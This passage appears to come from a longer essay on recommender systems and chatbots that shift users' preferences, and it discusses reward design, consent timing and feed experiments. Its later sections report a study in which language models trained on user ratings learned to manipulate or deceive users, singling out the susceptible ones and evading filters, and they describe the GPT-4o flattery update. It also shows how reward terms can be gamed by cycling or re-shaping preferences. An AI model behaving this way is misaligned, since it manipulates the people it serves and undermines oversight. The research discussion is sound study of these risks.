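Here C is the value that a person in state θ puts on moving from θ_t to θ_{t+1} through the system's action a_t. Because C depends on the action, the same change can have different values depending on how it comes about. The man who wants to like mushrooms could put a high value on learning to like them through recipes and a negative value on being made to like them by flashing images.

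A careless choice of C would give the system a new incentive to change someone's preferences back and forth. Suppose someone values gaining an interest in gardening at 5, and the designer scores losing it at 0. The system could build up the interest, let it fade and build it up again, collecting 5 points each time. Scoring the loss at −5 would bring the total for each cycle to zero.

The extension also does not settle which θ should supply C, because the person's view of a change may itself change. Carroll and colleagues consider only states that some policy can produce. They say that accounting for states of mind that people may aspire to but no policy can produce would require further difficult judgements.

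### Weighting the penalty by endorsement

A simpler option is to adjust the penalty on preference shifts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a feed could shift a user's preferences by 0.4, which would raise engagement by 0.3. With a plain penalty weighted at 1, the change scores 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the system doesn't make it for anyone, even people who would welcome it.

Let e be the extent to which a user endorses the shift, from 0 to 1. The designer could penalise only the unendorsed share:

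score = 0.3 − 0.4 × (1 − e)

If Maya endorses the shift at 0.9, the score is 0.26 and the system goes ahead. If Tom endorses it at 0.1, the score is −0.06 and the system does not go ahead.

The rule is more permissive than these two cases suggest. The score is positive whenever e is above 0.25, so the system would also change someone who endorsed the shift at only 0.3. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.5 would raise the threshold to 0.5, and a weight of 7.5 would raise it to 0.9, but a larger gain in engagement would lower it. With a weight of 1 and a gain above 0.4, the system would change even people who don't endorse the shift at all. A designer who wants refusal to work as a veto should therefore set a minimum value of e, below which the system gets no credit for the extra engagement.

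The weighted penalty also gives the system no reason to help with changes that reduce engagement. Someone might fully endorse losing her taste for celebrity gossip, so that e is 1 and there is no penalty. If the change would reduce engagement by 0.2, its score is still −0.2, so the system would leave her with a taste she wants to lose. A bonus for endorsed changes could correct this, but it would also reward the system for making people want to be different.

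### When to ask

The penalty works as intended only if the software records endorsement before the shift. Suppose it records Tom's endorsement afterwards, when the feed has changed his opinion of the hobby as well as his interest in it. If his endorsement has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, the score rises from −0.06 to 0.26. Changing his meta-preference therefore adds 0.32 to the score, slightly more than the 0.3 in engagement that the shift itself brings.

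The final reward objective and the reflective endorsement condition in *Constructive Alignment* have the same fault, because both depend on the preferences the person has at the end. A system could satisfy the endorsement condition by making people approve of what it had done, unless another condition, such as bounded influence, prevented it.

Asking people beforehand removes this reward, but their answers become outdated. Asking again every few months allows them to change their minds, but the system can then earn reward by changing their minds between questions. Someone the system has already changed, like the converted Bob, may also ask it to continue.

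One compromise is to use the lower of the answers from before and after the shift. If Tom's endorsement goes from 0.1 to 0.9, the software still uses 0.1, so the system gains nothing by persuading him. If Maya's goes from 0.9 to 0.1 because she regrets taking up chess, the software also uses 0.1 and the feed stops encouraging her. But Tom could then never withdraw his refusal. The designer could let him replace his old answer on his own initiative, perhaps after a few weeks without chess in his feed, though the system might still have prompted him to change his mind.

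A company could also test whether its recommender is changing what people endorse by randomly assigning users to the recommender or a reference feed and asking both groups the same questions. If approval of chess rose only among those using the recommender, the company should be wary of treating their later answers as consent. Some of them might have discovered that they liked chess, so this result would justify investigating further but wouldn't prove manipulation.

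The time of day may also matter. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people plan to wait for a larger reward but choose the immediate one when the moment arrives, and in which hunger and arousal change what they want. Someone absorbed in a feed at midnight may therefore consent to changes she would refuse the next morning. Asking her when she is away from the feed would probably better reveal her lasting wishes, but some people might reasonably say that their midnight preferences should count too.

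### The cost of asking

Nobody could answer a consent request for every post in a feed. Milli and colleagues note that survey answers are much rarer than engagement data, which makes them harder to predict and optimise. A designer could ask for consent by subject, and only when the predicted preference change is large. Models like those of Khambatta and colleagues could predict the remaining answers, and users could correct the mistakes.

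Platforms may have a commercial reason to accept some of this cost. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey responses about individual posts to help rank content can retain more users. But those surveys ask whether people are interested in a post, and a platform might be less willing to ask whether they want to lose that interest.

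People seem to like having some control, but how much varies. In *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opinions differed, but the median rating was 4, on the positive side, both for setting preferences in advance and for correcting results afterwards. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found signs that responses to being asked differed more between people than between tasks. Three of its participants then used a system for their own tasks over three days and were shown the profile it had built of how they liked to be asked. Three people are too few to establish much, but a fixed schedule of questions may well annoy some users and give others too little say.

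Repeated questions can wear people down until they agree to everything, as many do with cookie notices. They can also bring back the desire being asked about. A monthly message asking a former gambler whether he still wants to avoid gambling content would keep reminding him of gambling. For refusals like his, it would be better to keep applying the answer and give the person an easy way to change it.

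The answers are also more sensitive than a list of clicks. If a betting company had a record that someone wants to stop gambling, it could use it to tempt them, and a record of unwanted sexual desires could endanger a teenager whose parents saw it. A platform could store such answers on the user's own device, use them only for ranking and delete them when they expire. But software that infers people's meta-preferences from their behaviour would create the same record without asking them.

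## Testing for preference change in real feeds and chatbots

To find out whether its feed has made people keener on chess, a platform has to run an experiment that rules out other explanations for any rise in clicks on chess content.

### What an experiment has to include

Suppose the platform randomly assigns half of 10,000 volunteers to a feed with extra chess and leaves the rest on the usual feed. Everyone rates their interest in chess from 0 to 1 at the start and after eight weeks. The average rises from 0.30 to 0.50 with the extra chess and from 0.30 to 0.38 without it, perhaps because a world championship is under way. The estimated effect of the extra chess is 0.20 − 0.08, or 0.12. Without the comparison group, the platform would have estimated 0.20. If the volunteers had chosen their own feeds, the platform couldn't rule out that those who chose more chess were becoming keener on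 it anyway.

The platform then gives everyone the same feed for another eight weeks and asks again. If the gap has shrunk to 0.02, most of the effect faded after the extra exposure ended. If it is still close to 0.12, the extra chess has probably given people a lasting taste for it.

Ending a treatment doesn't put everyone on the same feed, because the recommender has learned from what people did during it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect lasted after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender, which learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. Judged by later engagement alone, the effect could have been mistaken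 for a change in users' tastes. The researchers also suggest that such interventions can uncover interests people already had. A safer follow-up would show both groups identical slates chosen without the recommender.

Identical slates don't remove differences in what people know, since one group may have learned from its feed that a chess documentary exists and is good. *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, a working paper on a field experiment at the film site MovieLens, addresses this by asking people what they believe about films they haven't seen. The researchers also randomised recommendations film by film for each person, so they could separate the effect of putting a film in front of someone from the effect of telling them something about it. A study of preference change needs similar questions about beliefs.

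### How much answers change without steering

People give different answers at different times even when no system is steering them. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't remember them.

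The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. For each repeated pair, they counted how often a person's answer differed from the one that person gave most often. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. People were most consistent on the easiest pairs, in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

A survey that asked each question once before and once after would find more change than this. Even if their underlying preference stays the same, someone who departs from their usual answer 6% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives two different answers about 11% of the time (2 × 0.06 × 0.94). For someone who departs from it 20% of the time, the figure is 32%.

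The range of 6% to 20% combines repeats a few minutes apart with repeats several days apart, so it isn't a rate of drift. Subtracting the disagreement within sessions from the disagreement between them would give a better estimate of that rate. The study has separate evidence of some drift. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12).

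Random inconsistency means that researchers need a larger sample, but it mostly cancels out in an average over many people, unlike a consistent trend. Nearly half of the participants belonged to groups that tended to base their choices on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and researchers couldn't tell which from their choices. If these people had been using a recommender, researchers without a comparison group might have blamed it for narrowing their preferences. The comparison group must answer the same questions equally often, because answering them may cause some of the change.

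Because answers vary this much, a designer who uses initial preferences as a baseline should record them over several sittings. But only 132 of the 1,410 people in the kidney study completed all five sessions with valid answers, so a follow-up after several months would need to start with many more people.

The percentages may not carry over to recommenders. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical medical decisions, which few people have firm views about. Tastes in music or news might be more stable over two weeks, and the researchers expect larger changes over longer periods.

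### Experiments on political feeds

The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is some of the best evidence that a deployed feed algorithm can change what people think. Its main result comes from 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, about half of whom switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Those who switched gave more weight to conservative policy priorities than those who stayed (by 0.11 standard deviations), and their views on the war in Ukraine were more favourable to the Kremlin (by 0.12). About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching had no detectable effect on party identification or hostility towards the other side.

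The researchers asked about policies and current events only in the final survey. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the survey can't show which individuals changed, or how much the comparison group changed over the summer.

Participants also stayed on their assigned feeds until the final survey, so there was no follow-up on a common feed. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effects last, based partly on whom people followed. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. They estimate that this raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in the switchers' chronological feeds by 9 percentage points. If everyone had then returned to the chronological feed, the two groups would still have seen different posts, and this could have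 caused any remaining gap in their views. This is another reason to use identical slates in a follow-up.

Another way to study feeds is to change only one kind of content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension used a language model to search the feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for some people and adding more of them for others. Each of the two treatments had its own comparison group, whose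 feeds were not changed.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs. The team says that changes of this size have taken about three years in the United States as a whole. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06), so the two versions are hard to compare, although the first cut exposure by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%.

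The reordering also affected people's moods. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. Measuring emotions only during scrolling could therefore lead researchers to mistake a brief mood for a lasting change. Piccardi and colleagues don't know whether the warmer and colder feelings lasted, because they didn't ask again.

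Reposts, likes and time spent on X didn't differ significantly between the groups, so an engagement dashboard wouldn't have shown the change in feelings. In this experiment at least, showing people fewer hostile posts didn't clearly reduce engagement.

Experiments on video recommendations have produced mostly null results. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants gave their views on gun control or the minimum wage, and a week later chose up to five videos to watch. After each video, the site offered four more. Some participants got three that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the others got an even split. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences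 of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did affect moderates' attitudes, so the measurements could detect some persuasion. This makes the null result for the recommendations more informative.

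| Experiment | People | Exposure | Effect on attitudes | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues: switching X's algorithm on | 1,206 | About 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current news | While still on the assigned feed |
| Gauthier and colleagues: switching it off | 3,759 | About 7 weeks | None detected | While still on the assigned feed |
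| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 | 1 week | 2.11 points warmer to the other party | The next day |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 | 1 week | 2.48 points colder to the other party | The next day |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted video recommendations | 8,883 across four experiments | 15 to 30 minutes | None detected | After viewing |

Liu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. An effect of 0.01 standard deviations a week would be too small to detect after half an hour of viewing, but it could reach about 0.5 in a year if it accumulated. They also cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges made people's news viewing more balanced without a detectable effect on their attitudes.

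A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no detectable political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people already followed explain this result too. They note that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment, which fits this explanation. But the platforms, years and outcomes all differ, so the explanation is tentative.

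These experiments measured attitudes and feelings much more than preferences. The ranking of policy priorities on X comes closest, because it concerns what people want the government to deal with first. But a participant might move immigration up the list because posts convinced them it was rising, even if they cared about the same things as before. Feelings towards the other party are a kind of liking, but they are weak evidence of what someone would choose to watch. The main outcomes also don't include whether participants welcomed the change, so the results can't separate the shifts Ashton and Franklin would accept from the ones they would reject.

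### Experiments on musical taste

Music studies come closer to measuring preferences as recommender researchers define them. In one early experiment, *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations*, listeners received each new song up to three times through Spotify's Discover Weekly playlist. A month later, they reported which songs they had gone back to. The more often they had received a song, the more likely they were to return to it. The mere-exposure rule predicts this result, and the one-month gap is longer than in most feed experiments. But people may also have returned to songs because they remembered them better.

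In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen followed people who used a tool for exploring unfamiliar genres. They note that new tastes take time to form, but earlier studies had nudged people away from their usual music only within a single session. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024), Liang and Willemsen randomly divided Spotify users into four groups for six weeks, varying how personalised the recommendations were and how the tool displayed them. The survey reports a residual change in users' listening profiles and suggests that combining nudges with personalisation could have long-term benefits.

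People who use an exploration tool presumably want their tastes to broaden, so the change it causes is more likely to be welcome than a shift caused by an ordinary feed. But a listening profile records behaviour, so it could have kept changing without any further change in taste if Spotify's own recommendations had adapted to the new genres. Asking participants at the start which genres they hoped to like, and offering everyone the same unfamiliar songs at the end, would have made the result easier to interpret.

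### Horizons and the 2022 estimation method

The feed experiments don't show whether a long-horizon system steers people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Piccardi and colleagues' extension followed a fixed rule for moving posts, and Liu and colleagues fixed the mix of recommendations in advance, so neither system could learn to change users in order to earn more reward later. X's algorithm learns from engagement, but Gauthier and colleagues compared it with a chronological feed, not with a version trained over a different horizon. They note that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling researchers.

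A company could test for steering directly by training a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one on the same data with the same measure of engagement. It would randomly assign users to one or the other for several months, then compare the two groups' tastes on identical slates. If the long-horizon group had moved further towards tastes that bring more engagement, that would be evidence of steering. The test would also expose people to the effect the company was worried about, so it would be best to start with a small trial of willing participants.

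Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method was meant to give a forecast before any such exposure. No one appears to have published work applying it to real platform data, though companies may have run private tests. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, a 2024 review, describes the method as a proposal. The review also mentions Wang and colleagues' 2023 work on learning from data what influences users' preferences, but says that it deals mainly with outside causes and not necessarily with the effects of recommendations.

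Large platforms could test the method with experiments they already know how to run. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* reports an experiment in which Netflix divided users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films, unscripted shows or titles in a particular language, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. The variation was no larger than in the company's routine tests of its algorithm. The researchers used the experiment to check their model's estimates of how recommendations affect what people watch.

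A company could train Carroll and colleagues' networks on records from before such an experiment and forecast how each group's preferences would change. After the experiment, it could show everyone identical slates for a week and compare their choices with the forecast. If the network predicted that people who had seen more unscripted shows would choose them 4 percentage points more often than other users, but the actual gap was 1 point, the company would know that the network had exaggerated the effect. Choices on identical slates still wouldn't reveal preferences directly, but a forecast that failed this test would be a poor basis for a penalty.

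### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

The evidence of learned manipulation is clearer for chatbots than for recommenders, though it comes from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get good ratings from users simulated by another language model. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this brought better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

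Such targeting would be very hard to detect in an experiment that compares averages. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by 30 points on a 100-point scale and left the rest alone, the average would change by 0.6 points. Piccardi and colleagues designed their experiment to detect changes of about 2 points. A company would have to look separately at people who are likely to be susceptible, or at the largest individual changes, where false alarms are common because people's answers are ordinarily somewhat inconsistent.

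Williams and colleagues also tried safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes used subtler manipulation. This is early work, and the researchers decided which simulated users would be susceptible. It shows what a model can learn to do for a good rating, but not whether real users' preferences would change.

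A deployed model showed a milder form of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update within three days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

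Before the full release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the good test results. Comparing users of two versions is the right way to find out how a system affects people, but this comparison measured whether users liked the model, and a flattering model can be expected to do well on that. OpenAI's account covers the model's behaviour and gives no evidence on whether users' preferences changed during those few days.

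### Persuasion and wanting

Experiments on AI persuasion are much larger, and some include the follow-up that most feed studies lack. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. In the conversations they followed up, 36–42% of the initial effect remained after a month. Newer models may be more persuasive.

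These results concern what people believe and which policies they support. A man who wants shorter journeys may come to support a new bus lane because a chatbot convinces him that it will reduce traffic. He still wants shorter journeys, so if he later learns that the bus lane made traffic worse, he will probably change his mind again. If the chatbot had instead led him to care less about his journey and more about the environment, it would have changed his preferences, and learning that traffic got worse might not change his mind.

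An experiment could separate changed beliefs from changed preferences by asking about the trade-offs behind an opinion. Before and after the conversations, participants could say how many extra minutes of travel they would accept for a given reduction in pollution. Because the question specifies both outcomes, a new belief about what bus lanes do shouldn't change the answer much. A lasting change in the answer would be better evidence of a changed preference than a change in support for the policy.

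There is much less evidence on whether months of ordinary conversation change what people want. Researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in one respect, such as whether they were trained to get high immediate ratings from users, and ask participants at the start which of their tastes and goals they would like to keep. After several months of use and a few weeks without the chatbot, the researchers could repeat the questions and show participants their original answers. Someone who had wanted to stay close to her friends but now preferred to spend her evenings with the chatbot could then say whether she was glad of the change, and the researchers could compare her view with what she had wanted at the start.
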